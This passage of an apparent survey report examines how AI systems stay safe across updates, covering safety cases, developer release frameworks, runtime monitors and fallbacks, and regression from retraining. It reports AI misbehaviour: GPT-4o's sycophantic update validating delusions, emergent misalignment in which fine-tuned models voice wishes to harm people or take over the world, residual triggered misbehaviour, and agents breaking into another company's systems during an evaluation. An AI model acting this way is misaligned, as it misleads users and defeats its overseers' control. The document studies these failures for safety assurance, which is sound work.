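The indicators can be slow to reveal failures. If B missed 5% of urgent letters, it would miss five a week, and the nurse would have about a 41% chance of finding at least one each Friday. On average, she would find the first after about two and a half weeks, when B had missed about 12. If B missed 1%, still ten times the claimed rate, she would take about ten weeks on average to find one. A company with millions of users gets its statistics much faster, if it can recognise failures.

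*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* offers a pattern for arguing that a system "remains acceptably safe" after an update. The developer shows that it followed a controlled procedure for updates and rollback, that the new version is not significantly worse than the old one on safety tests, that the indicators are within their limits, and that someone approved the revised safety case. The weak part is the comparison with the old version, which a developer could pass by testing very little. If version A caught 90 of 100 urgent letters and version B caught 83 of another 100, the usual test would not count the drop as statistically significant. The X-ray maker's plan avoided this problem by requiring proof that the new version performed above a set minimum.

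The idea has had little practical use so far. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) worked it through for an aircraft that taxis by itself, linking safety indicators to the safety case's risk model so that measurements could revise the estimated risk. *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* (Buysse, Tloul and colleagues, 2025) applied it to robots that work beside people and found that practical applications were still scarce.

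### Which changes call for new tests

The largest developers publish frameworks that set out when they will test a model for the most severe risks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. At each deployment the framework covers, OpenAI measures the model's abilities in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity, and in improving AI itself. A model that crosses the "High" threshold in any of these areas needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that crosses the "Critical" threshold needs them while it is still in development. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the framework was still the foundation of its approach, alongside a new document written for Californian and European law.

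The framework also states that more frequent releases need evaluations that can keep pace, with occasional deeper checks to confirm that the quick ones are reliable. Fortune (2025) quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who welcomed the update overall but objected that the company no longer had to run safety tests on fine-tuned models. The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had shortened its safety reviews considerably since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, who led this work at OpenAI, replied that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance".

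Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used to set numerical thresholds for when a model needed a comprehensive risk assessment. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a model needed one if its performance in risky areas corresponded to at least four times the effective compute of the last model assessed that way, or if six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Effective compute counts better training methods as well as more computing power. The officer in charge of the policy could also order an assessment. Otherwise, the model needed no further testing for these risks.

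The six-month interval was originally three months. Anthropic (2026) explains in the policy's change log that it finished one round three days late and extended the interval to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. Testing on a short schedule can therefore weaken the evidence.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, relies mainly on regular risk reports. Every three to six months, the company publishes one report on all its publicly deployed models, rather than one for each release. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. For certain internal models, it has 30 days to publish this analysis. An analysis in a system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model, also counts. A series of modest improvements might therefore never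 trigger a separate analysis, because the point of comparison can move up with each one. The regular report should still cover them within six months.

Google DeepMind's framework also provides for safety cases, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, so a change that undermined the case for a model would in principle reopen it.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's triggers depend mostly on a model's capabilities, so a new version that is no more capable than the old one but treats its users worse would be unlikely to activate them.

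### The update that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT. VentureBeat (2025) reported that this version praised nearly any idea users put forward and even supported delusions and destructive plans. OpenAI called the fault sycophancy, which in a chatbot means telling people what they want to hear. The company said the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

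The April update combined several changes. After basic training, OpenAI adjusts a model by reinforcement learning, scoring its answers with several reward signals and making high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The update was meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of the user, and newer data, and it added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The STS-41D timing fault built up in much the same way.

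The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and none of them mentioned sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time and discouraged sycophancy in its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, but none of its pre-deployment tests measured it. OpenAI weighed the testers' doubts against the users' ratings and decided to launch the new version.

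The A/B test probably had little chance of exposing the fault because it counted thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had just trained the model partly to earn. NASA's parallel certification could miss wrong I-loads for a similar reason. A longer or larger A/B test would not have helped unless OpenAI had also measured something that users' approval did not influence.

OpenAI withdrew the update fairly quickly. It started the release on Thursday 24 April, finished it on Friday, and watched early use over the weekend. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night staff changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the effect, and on Monday they began a full return to the previous version. That took about 24 hours, because they had to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults. Most users therefore had the new version for three or four days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in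 GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

Monitoring found the fault, and rollback removed it. But some of the experts had already seen the worst of it, and the model broke a standard that the company itself had written. Fortune (2025) again quoted Adler, who found it concerning that OpenAI had deployed a model "that so clearly has different goals than they want for it".

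OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its pre-deployment checks. It promised to consider blocking launches over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B results looked good. For some releases, it planned an optional early phase in which volunteers would try the new version. It also concluded that there was "no such thing as a 'small' launch" and promised to tell users about small changes too. It had not actively announced the April update because it expected the effect to be subtle.

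### A release that testing stopped

In September 2026 OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra over lapses in honesty and restraint its tests had found. The decision is consistent with the company's 2025 promise, which listed deception and reliability among the grounds for blocking a launch. The company had also tightened its procedures for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said that model had to pass an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend, before staff could use it internally.

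The two cases differ mainly in whether the company had a measurement of the fault that could stop the launch. In 2025 it had no pre-launch test for sycophancy and launched despite its experts' unease. In 2026 it measured the decline and acted on it, at some commercial cost.

The decision is good evidence that a developer's own checks can stop a release, but much weaker evidence for monitoring and rollback, which played no part in it. An aviation authority that wanted every version requalified would ask for the same kind of tests before release, and for an assessor from outside the company. We also can't tell from one blocked release how often faulty versions pass.

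### Harm before the rollback

The main objection to this approach is that users bear the risk of finding the faults. The people who used ChatGPT that April had not agreed to test a new personality, and most of them could not have known there was one. Rolling back restored the old model but could not undo anything people had done on the new one's advice.

A company cannot withdraw a model after publishing its weights, because anyone can copy them. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety* quotes OpenAI's chief executive explaining why the company postponed such a release, saying that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". Rollback also doesn't help with harm that occurs before release. In July 2026, during an evaluation, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company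 that hosts AI models. The following month, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that safeguards had to cover every stage of training.

Supporters reply that slower release also harms people. A freeze keeps old faults in service, as it did on the Shuttle. A company that can replace a model within a day can correct a faulty one just as quickly. Experience with each release can also improve the next. OpenAI reports strengthening its protections against cyber misuse with every launch after February 2026. Using volunteers and keeping the first stages of a release small reduce the number of people who encounter a fault without having agreed to the risk.

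The case for frequent releases is strong when failures are mild, quick to notice and easy to reverse. A chatbot that becomes long-winded after an update meets all three conditions. The clinic's letter-sorter does not, because a missed letter may go unnoticed for weeks while the patient gets worse. A model that helps someone build a weapon is a worse case, because a single success could cause irreversible harm.

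Developers accept the need to check before release for the gravest risks, such as those behind OpenAI's "Critical" level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out that level in August 2026, and that it expanded its tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. It restarted a large training run only on 28 August, after putting the new requirements in place. OpenAI still depends partly on its users to find problems with a model's manner and habits that the tests have missed.

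## The case for keeping the learned part out of the safety argument

When Shuttle programmers changed a line of code, a change request or discrepancy report gave the reason, a requirement stated what the new code should do, and colleagues read the code. A developer who freezes a weights file can prove that every copy is identical, but has no equivalent reason, requirement or review for the weights in it. After STS-126, engineers traced a failed antenna handover to one misplaced halfword and patched it. They could seldom trace a neural network's wrong answer to a cause they could fix in the same way.

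Cofer (2020), of the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, explains the problem in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* using DO-178C, a standard that requires developers to show that software meets its requirements and does nothing else. They run tests derived from the requirements and look for code that the tests never reached, since unexplained code may do something unintended. A network performs the same arithmetic on every image, so a single image can exercise nearly all of its code without testing what the network has learned. Like the FAA, Cofer concludes that engineers cannot trace a learned component's code to any design intent.

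AMLAS and similar methods try to fill this gap with evidence about data and test results. On the fourth view of release, engineers should stop making safety claims about the weights. The safety argument would instead rest on a small conventional component that people can specify, read and verify, and that limits what the learned part can do. Engineers call this runtime assurance. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes it as the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced controllers, until someone can prove the properties of neural networks directly.

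### Simplex and the upgrade problem

The Simplex architecture, the best-known form of runtime assurance, began as a way to make software updates safe. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory manager who refused a proven improvement because the last change to the control code had stopped production.

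Redundant computers did not solve this. Suppose three computers run a plant and the majority decides each command. If engineers upgrade one computer, the other two outvote it, however good the upgrade is. If they upgrade two and the new software has a bug, the two faulty computers outvote the correct one. Sha and colleagues call this the upgrade paradox.

Simplex checks a controller by its effect on the plant. Engineers divide the plant's possible states into normal ones, ones that cause damage or injury, and hazardous ones in between. They write a condition that excludes the damaging states and does not refer to the controller's inner workings. Any controller may run while the plant meets the condition, and a simple trusted controller takes over if the plant is about to violate it. The Shuttle's backup flight software was also a separate fallback, but the crew had to notice the problem and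 switch to it.

In a demonstration, Sha and colleagues used a personal computer to balance an inverted pendulum, a rod standing on its end. They invited audience members to rewrite the control software while it ran and to insert any bugs they liked. They report that these changes could improve the control but not degrade it. The example suited the method because it is easy to define when a rod is falling over.

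### The monitor, the fallback and the switch

The standards body ASTM International turned the idea into a practice for drones. Its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) describes a system that works roughly as follows.

1. The learned controller, which ASTM calls a complex function, normally issues the commands. Nobody needs to have shown that it is safe.
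2. A conventional program checks the sensor readings, for example by rejecting impossible values and comparing independent measurements, and passes the result to the monitor.
3. The monitor continuously compares the vehicle's state, or the controller's commands, with a limit.
4. When the vehicle or the commands pass the limit, the monitor tells a switch to take commands from the fallback instead, which is a verified function that keeps the vehicle safe.
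5. The monitor may return control to the learned controller once its behaviour is acceptable again.

Engineers have to develop everything except the learned controller to the level of assurance that the hazard requires. They also need an outer limit that marks where safe operation ends and an inner limit that triggers the switch to the fallback early enough for it to work.

In an invented example, a neural network drives an airport baggage tractor that must never cross a line beside a taxiway. The tractor is moving towards the line at 5 metres per second. It can accelerate at 2 metres per second squared and brake at 2.5, and up to 0.2 seconds may pass between the monitor's measurement and the brakes taking hold. The monitor must assume that the network accelerates as hard as it can during that time. The tractor then covers 1.04 metres and reaches 5.4 metres per second, and braking takes another

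5.4² ÷ (2 × 2.5) = 5.83 metres.

With half a metre added for sensor error, the monitor must apply the brakes when the line is 7.4 metres away. Every number in the calculation describes the motor, the brakes or the sensors, so replacing the network's weights does not change the result.

ASTM also requires engineers to identify the conditions in which the monitor can detect trouble and the fallback can deal with it, and to use the system only in those conditions. The tractor's brakes would not achieve the assumed 2.5 on ice, so the tractor must not operate there without a new calculation.

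Engineers disagree about how much they must prove about the fallback. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one school that requires extensive verification of the fallback and the monitor, and another that assumes nothing about the fallback. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks made while the system runs can replace advance verification of the fallback. In one case study, the method prevented collisions within groups of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks that occasionally issued unsafe commands.

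### Evidence from aircraft

In 2014, the US Air Force began fitting its F-16 fighters with a system of this kind, in which the pilot takes the place of the learned controller. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System predicts the aircraft's path over the terrain. When a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up, and then returns control to the pilot. Hook and Skoog's presentation, *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, credited the system with saving nine lives up to that time.

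*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports flight tests of a newer method on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. The program, Guardrails, continually predicts whether a backup manoeuvre started now would keep the aircraft within its limits. As the aircraft approaches a limit, Guardrails gradually mixes more of the backup command into the pilot's, giving the backup full control if necessary.

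Guardrails enforced limits on g-force, altitude and geographical area, alone and in combination, in 14 test scenarios over five flights. The pilot deliberately tried to break some of the limits, and all of them held. Fourteen scenarios are far too few to establish a low failure rate, so the safety claim rests mainly on the mathematics and the model of how the aircraft flies. The flights didn't include a neural network, but the method assumes nothing about where the commands come from, so a pilot trying to break the limits is a reasonable substitute for a badly trained network.

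Learned controllers have flown the same aircraft with safety pilots on board who could disconnect them at any time. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that they flew practice dogfights against crewed F-16s in 2023, coming as close as 2,000 feet. The safety pilots never had to disconnect the AI during the dogfights. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights, a pace the Shuttle's procedures would never have allowed.

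Cofer tested the approach on a network he had deliberately trained poorly. It used camera images to estimate a taxiing aircraft's distance from the centre line. Monitors made their own estimates from satellite positioning, conventional image processing and inertial sensors, and could slow or stop the aircraft. In one demonstration, the team trained the network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon. In another, they trained it on afternoon images and ran it at noon. Both times the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe.

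### What becomes the frozen baseline

Under this approach, the developer freezes the monitor, the fallback, the switch, the limits and the description of the vehicle, but can change the network much more freely. The standards body ASTM revised its practice in 2021 partly so that developers could upgrade the complex function after certification with minimal changes to the approval, but each aviation authority still decides what it will accept.

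Findeisen, Hirt and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer*, tested how far one fixed safety component can protect a changing network. In their simulation, the network proposed accelerations for a drone flying through narrow mazes, and a fixed calculation moved any proposal outside a safe range back inside it. They tested the network at successive stages of training. Without the safety layer, every flight by the untrained network hit a wall. With the layer, no flight touched a wall at any stage, but the untrained network never reached its goal. A developer therefore still has to test whether each new version does its job.

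For the baggage tractor, the consequences of a change would be roughly these.

| Change | Safety argument | What the developer still checks |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained network | Mostly stands | Whether the tractor does its work, and how often the monitor intervenes |
| Larger network on the same computer | Stands if the monitor still runs on time | Timing under full load |
| Heavier trailers | Reopened | Braking tests and a new trigger distance |
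| Another airport | Reopened | The position of every line, and the slope and surface of the ground |

Retraining can still affect safety by changing the number of interventions. Suppose the emergency brakes fail once in 1,000 uses and version A of the network needs them once in 10,000 hours. The tractor then crosses the line about once in 10 million hours. If version B needs the brakes once in 100 hours, the tractor crosses the line about once in 100,000 hours, although the brakes and the monitor are the same. The frozen baseline should therefore include a maximum rate of interventions that each new version must not exceed. ASTM advises designers not to use runtime assurance to make up for a poor complex function.

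Testing how often the network needs the brakes is much easier than testing safety directly. About 30,000 hours without an intervention would show with 95% confidence that the network needs the brakes less than once in 10,000 hours. Showing directly that the tractor crosses the line less than once in 10 million hours would take about 30 million hours without a crossing. The easier test is only enough if the brakes are no more likely to fail in situations that confuse the network than in others. A wet surface that reflects light could both confuse the network and make the brakes fail.

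The frozen part can also be wrong, as the Shuttle's 1.61 g limit was, but engineers can recalculate a limit and read a monitor's code.

### Sensors, shared faults and cautious fallbacks

A monitor can enforce a limit only on something it can measure. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) compares two ways of protecting learned controllers that keep small drones apart when satellite navigation is unreliable. Correcting the controller's observations, by giving it a worst-case estimate of where the other drones were, cut near collisions by 90%, while correcting its actions gave no measurable safety benefit.

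This result counts against the fourth view. The second method worked better because the controller had learned to resolve conflicts over several steps, and the first method overrode that skill. But a safety case for the second method depends on what the network learned, so retraining the network would require reviewing the safety case again.

The monitor may also be as hard to verify as the network, which Cofer lists as a potential problem. Checking an altitude limit takes only a reliable altimeter, but a monitor that recognises pedestrians may need a neural network of its own. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies Simplex to perception and notes that duplicating computers still leaves learned systems exposed to shared faults. Using different sensors and algorithms, as Cofer's taxiing monitors did, reduces that exposure.

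A cautious fallback can make the whole system less useful. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, point out that a Simplex system can let its fast controller operate only within the region from which engineers have proved that the fallback can recover. When the simulated drones flew through 72 further mazes, a network trained on few examples hit a wall in 18 of 1,296 flights. Adding the safety layer prevented every collision, but fewer flights reached the goal. The guarantee also did not cover wind, and gusts pushed some drones out of their calculated safe area.

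### Systems without a written limit

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that engineers must design the switching rule for each system. This is feasible for a tractor, but a general-purpose text assistant has thousands of uses, and for most of them nobody can write a short rule that separates harmful answers from good ones. The flattering GPT-4o update broke no rule that a simple program could have checked. A developer can train a second model to judge the first one's answers, and this may work well, but the second model's weights are no easier to trace than the first's.

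Assistants also lack a reliably safe fallback. The tractor can stop, but refusing to answer can harm someone asking what to do about a drug overdose. A fixed message with an emergency number would be better, but it would help only if the monitor recognised the emergency.

Some systems that process text can still have a useful safety limit if the limit applies to the work around the network. A simple program cannot check whether the clinic's letter-sorter has missed an urgent letter, because if it could, the clinic would not need the network. But the clinic could require a nurse to read every letter within two working days and use the network only to set the order in which letters are read. The claim that no urgent letter waits longer than two working days would then depend on staffing and a conventional clock, so the developer could retrain the network without revisiting that claim. The clinic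 would still need other evidence if some patients cannot wait that long.

Assistants that take actions offer more places to set limits. A conventional program can cap spending, block access to certain files, or require a person to approve a deletion. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) similarly checks a vehicle's high-level commands against restricted areas, required checkpoints and the remaining budget. These checks do not establish whether a permitted purchase is sensible. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) supports such limits, holding that systems built on large general-purpose models should not have unconstrained authority over safety-critical behaviour.

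Limits on software agents also depend more on the weights than the tractor's brakes do. A new network cannot change the friction between tyres and tarmac, but a more capable agent may find a gap in its restrictions that the previous version missed. A developer who relies on such restrictions therefore has to retest them with each more capable model, even if the code that enforces them has not changed.

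## Whether a small change to a model has small effects

Supporters of the four views first disagree about how much of version A's evidence still counts for version B. If a developer could show that a change affects only certain behaviour, the old tests of everything else would still hold, and a small change would need only a small recheck. Otherwise, every change would need the full set of tests. The answer matters most to people who favour advance approval or frequent releases, because they want to release a new version after fewer checks than the first one passed.

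### Tracing a change through code

Programmers set such a limit with change-impact analysis. Suppose the clinic's booking program has a function that formats dates, which the reminder letters and the staff rota call but billing does not. A programmer who changes the function has to retest it, the reminders, the rota and anything that calls them. Shared data creates further links. If the reminder function also writes to the address table that billing reads, a change to the reminders can affect the bills, although neither function calls the other.

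Tools can do much of this automatically. *Addressing the Regression Test Problem with Change Impact Analysis for Ada* (2016) describes a tool that records which parts of a program use which others and which parts each test runs. If package A uses package B and B changes, the programmer reruns every test that covers A.

Engineers call an analysis safe if it selects everything the change can affect, and precise if it selects nothing else. A more detailed analysis can be much more precise. In an example from *Managing Object-Oriented Integration and Regression Testing*, analyzing whole classes (large blocks of code) meant retesting all five. Analyzing the methods inside the classes showed that only the changed method and one other needed retesting, which cut the work by about 90%.

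The analysis is only as accurate as its map of the links. *A Learning Algorithm for Change Impact Prediction* (2015) illustrates how one missing link makes the analysis overlook a test that the change will break. The fix that caused trouble on STS-126 affected the antenna software only through the layout of memory, which a map of function calls would not show.

A neural network has no comparable map. Nearly every input passes through nearly every weight, so a safe analysis would select every test after every retraining, which is why the runway detector needed a full retest. Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* that developers cannot apply ordinary methods such as unit tests, which check one part of a program at a time. Some large models send each input through only a portion of their weights, but nobody assigned those portions to particular tasks.

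Without a map, developers have to find out by experiment how far a change spreads.

### Retraining with nothing changed but chance

The smallest possible retraining keeps the same data and method and changes only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training, such as the starting weights.

Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, trained the same image classifier five times on a standard set of small pictures. Each run reached an accuracy of about 91.7%, but any two of the models disagreed on about 8% of the test pictures. Giving the runs identical starting weights reduced the disagreement to just under 6%. With every source of randomness fixed, runs on ordinary processors produced identical models. Models trained on graphics processors, which developers normally use for training, still disagreed on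 3.7% of the pictures because the hardware's calculations were not fully repeatable.

Changing only the random seed used to fine-tune a language model can change its individual answers while barely changing its average accuracy. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned one model on 13 tasks with five seeds each. Agreement between runs on individual answers ranged from about 68% to 98% across tasks. On a set of yes-or-no questions, average accuracy was 85.05% and hardly varied, but two runs were both right on only 82.44% of the questions. About 2.6% of the questions therefore went from right to wrong between two models that were about equally accurate, and a similar share went from wrong to right.

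Researchers call a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong a negative flip. A positive flip is the reverse, and the two determine the change in accuracy:

accuracy change = positive flips − negative flips.

Xie and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, on seven tasks, then repeated the training with new seeds and measured negative flips, the cases that the first model got right and the second got wrong. Average accuracy fell only from 84.6% to 84.1%, but 4.3% of all test cases were negative flips, and 11.4% were on the task with the fewest training examples. On the task of judging whether two questions meant the same thing, switching to a larger BERT raised accuracy by 0.35 points. Negative flips were 2.82% of cases, which implies that the larger model corrected 3.17%, so it broke almost as many answers as it fixed.

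The effect also occurs outside benchmarks. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) cites Riley and Collins, who rebuilt a clinical risk model 1,000 times on resampled patient data and found that the estimates for individual patients varied considerably between versions.

These experiments are evidence against assuming that a new version will handle each case as the old one did, but they are weaker evidence about systems that are nearly always right. Bhojanapalli and colleagues prove that two models cannot disagree more often than the sum of their error rates. If versions A and B of the letter-sorter each miss fewer than one urgent letter in 1,000, they disagree on fewer than two in 1,000. But to use this limit, the clinic has to know B's error rate, which is what it wanted to find out.

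### Updates that break old answers

Developers usually change more than the seed. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive releases of four families of open models with seven to nine billion weights. They made each model pick its most probable word at every step, so random sampling could not explain the differences in the answers. The table shows the results for the change from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3.

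| Test | Change in accuracy | Answers the old model got right | Of those, wrong in the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | +3.1 points | 1,196 | 31 (2.6%) |
| Competition mathematics | +7.5 points | 3,437 | 180 (5.2%) |
| Short programming tasks | +2.8 points | 296 | 40 (13.5%) |
| Exam questions in many subjects | +2.1 points | 1,245 | 365 (29.3%) |
| Graduate science questions | +4.5 points | 147 | 61 (41.5%) |

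(Sheng and Lu count negative flips as a share of the answers that the old model got right. Xie and colleagues count them as a share of all cases, which gives lower figures.)

The new model scored higher on every test, but on each it also got some questions wrong that the old one had answered correctly. The largest losses make the problem look worse than it is. On the graduate science questions, the old model got 147 of 448 right, while guessing among four options would have got about 112. Many of its correct answers were probably lucky guesses, and a new model would guess correctly on different questions. In school mathematics, where the old model was right about nine times in ten, the new one kept more than 97% of the old model's correct answers. But the losses depended on the update as well as the subject. When Mistral's model moved from version 0.2 to 0.3, its school mathematics score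 rose by 12.7 points, but it lost 23.6% of its old correct answers.

Larger commercial models have the same problem. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama grade how well a passage answered a search query, using the same instructions for each version, and compared the grades with people's. With one set of instructions, replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini lowered exact agreement from 55.8% to 35.6%. With another set, the same update raised agreement from 39.0% to 45.1%. A customer could not have predicted the second result from the first. Repeated runs of the Gemini models gave almost the same overall scores, so chance does not explain the changes between those versions.

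Some failures are more in the form of an answer than in its content. In the small manual trial from *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), one version of Claude wrote JavaScript where the task called for Python, and another wrapped its output in extra information that a receiving program would not be written to handle. Results on tasks involving databases and logins stayed stable across the versions.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

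Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, sent the same questions to the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4's accuracy at deciding whether a number was prime fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The instructions asked for step-by-step reasoning, but GPT-4's average response shrank from 638 characters in March to about four in June, enough for little more than "Yes" or "No".

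Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become less able. An early reply, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, disputed this. The first version of the study had tested the models on 500 numbers, all of them prime. When the critics added 500 non-primes, they found that the March model almost always answered "prime" and the June model almost always answered "not prime". Both were mostly guessing, and the all-prime test had favored the March model's guess. The critics also pointed out that the study had marked the June model's programs as failures because they contained surrounding text, without checking whether the code was correct.

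Chen and colleagues later added 500 non-primes to the test, which produced the figures above. These were easier to rule out than the critics' non-primes, which had no factor below 30. About two-thirds of the non-primes between 1,000 and 20,000 end in an even digit or a 5. A program that rejected numbers with those endings and called everything else prime would score about 84% on the revised test, the same as GPT-4 in March. GPT-4 may not have worked that way, but its score is weak evidence that it could test for primes.

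The critics distinguish a model's capability from its behaviour, meaning what it does in response to a particular prompt. Developers build capabilities mainly in the long first stage of training, and can easily change behaviour through later fine-tuning. On this account, GPT-4's behaviour had changed but its capabilities had not declined. That is a good answer to the claim that GPT-4 got worse, but it doesn't make the old test results apply to the changed model. An assurance argument depends on what a system does with the input it receives, and the critics themselves say that a change in behaviour can break a customer's product just as a lost capability can. According to Chen and colleagues, the ChatLog project, which recorded ChatGPT's answers over time, reported smaller changes, with most shifts on common benchmarks below 5%.

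### Side effects of narrow training

Fine-tuning a model for one job may also change how it behaves elsewhere. In 2023 Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, so that it complies with harmful requests it previously refused. Even harmless fine-tuning data can have this effect. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, cite a 2025 study by Rim and colleagues, who found that harmless fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.51% in models that use all their weights for every input.

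In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of insecure code. When asked about unrelated subjects, the model then sometimes said that it was willing to harm people or wanted to take over the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein note that the rate of misaligned answers was about 20% on eight questions that Betley's team had picked for their interesting answers, and 6% on 48 questions fixed beforehand.

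Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. They trained one copy of each model on 5,400 examples of insecure code and another on secure code. Both copies then completed 240 sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do to someone who had betrayed their trust. One model wrote that it would end the friendship when trained on secure code, but described threatening the person with a gun when trained on insecure code. Comparing the two copies separates the effect of the insecure code from that of fine-tuning in general.

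GPT-4o misbehaved as before. Of the 12 open models, only two misbehaved with both of the random seeds tried, and three more did so with one seed. For most of the models, the narrow change had no consistent broad effect of this kind. But the two that misbehaved consistently had 235 billion and 671 billion weights, so results from small models may not hold for large ones. Both send each input through only part of their weights, which did not prevent the broad effect. The three inconsistent models show that a model can misbehave after one training run even if it did not after another.

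Later work describes the effect as more common. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) calls it robust across model families, sizes and fine-tuning methods. The training data may account for much of the difference. Schreiber and Goldstein cite Chua and colleagues, who found no misalignment in a 32-billion-weight Qwen model after training on insecure code, but a rate of about 42% in the same model after training on medical data. The kind of misbehaviour also varies. Insecure code tends to produce models that seek control or violate privacy, while incorrect advice tends to produce models that recommend harmful things. A developer who tests only for control-seeking and privacy violations could miss the harmful recommendations.

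*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* also reports that training a single rank-1 adapter, a very small add-on that leaves the model's original weights unchanged, can produce the effect. The number of weights a developer changes is therefore a poor guide to how broad the effects will be.

### Keeping the effects small

Several methods reduce negative flips. Xie and colleagues tried two of them on BERT retrained with new random seeds. Ordinary retraining had produced negative flips on 4.3% of cases.

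- In distillation, the developer penalises the new model during training for departing from the old model's answers. This cut negative flips to 3.0% and slightly raised accuracy.
- In an ensemble, several models vote on each answer. Five models trained with different seeds cut negative flips to 1.9%, because the vote averages out the accidents of each run. The developer has to run all five.

In the move to the larger BERT, distillation worked better than voting, but 2.9% of cases still flipped. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) proposes mixing the old and new weights, and *MUSCLE* (2024) proposes adding a small trained component that keeps the new model compatible with the old. The added component helped most when the two versions performed about equally well, which is also when negative flips were most frequent.

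Schreiber and Goldstein found that models trained to write insecure code learned the skill before they began to misbehave on other subjects, so training could often be stopped in time. In five of the seven training runs that led to such misbehaviour, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the new skill. In the other two, stopping early kept 75% and 87% of the skill. With GPT-4o, whose intermediate versions outsiders cannot obtain, training in much smaller steps reduced the misbehaviour by about three-quarters.

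This is some of the best evidence that developers can contain a change, but doing so depends on having a test for the fault. The researchers chose as their stopping point the last version that was not significantly worse on their 240 sentences, so a fault that those sentences did not touch would not have stopped the training. Some misbehaviour may also remain hidden, since one of the early-stopped models did no better than its fully trained counterpart on prompts designed to provoke it.

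*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reviews several other remedies that also lower the rate of misbehaviour but leave it recoverable. In one case, three methods that developers use in practice reduced misbehaviour, but what remained appeared only in response to particular triggers, some of them harmless prompts. An ordinary regression test would probably miss such a fault.

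### Predicting which cases will break

If developers could predict which cases a change would affect, they would not need to prevent every side effect, because testers could concentrate on those cases. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' internal activity on a set of test questions before any narrow training, and used it to predict how well the models would behave on the same questions afterwards. This result is encouraging because the prediction comes before the change, but it covers only questions that somebody has already thought to ask.

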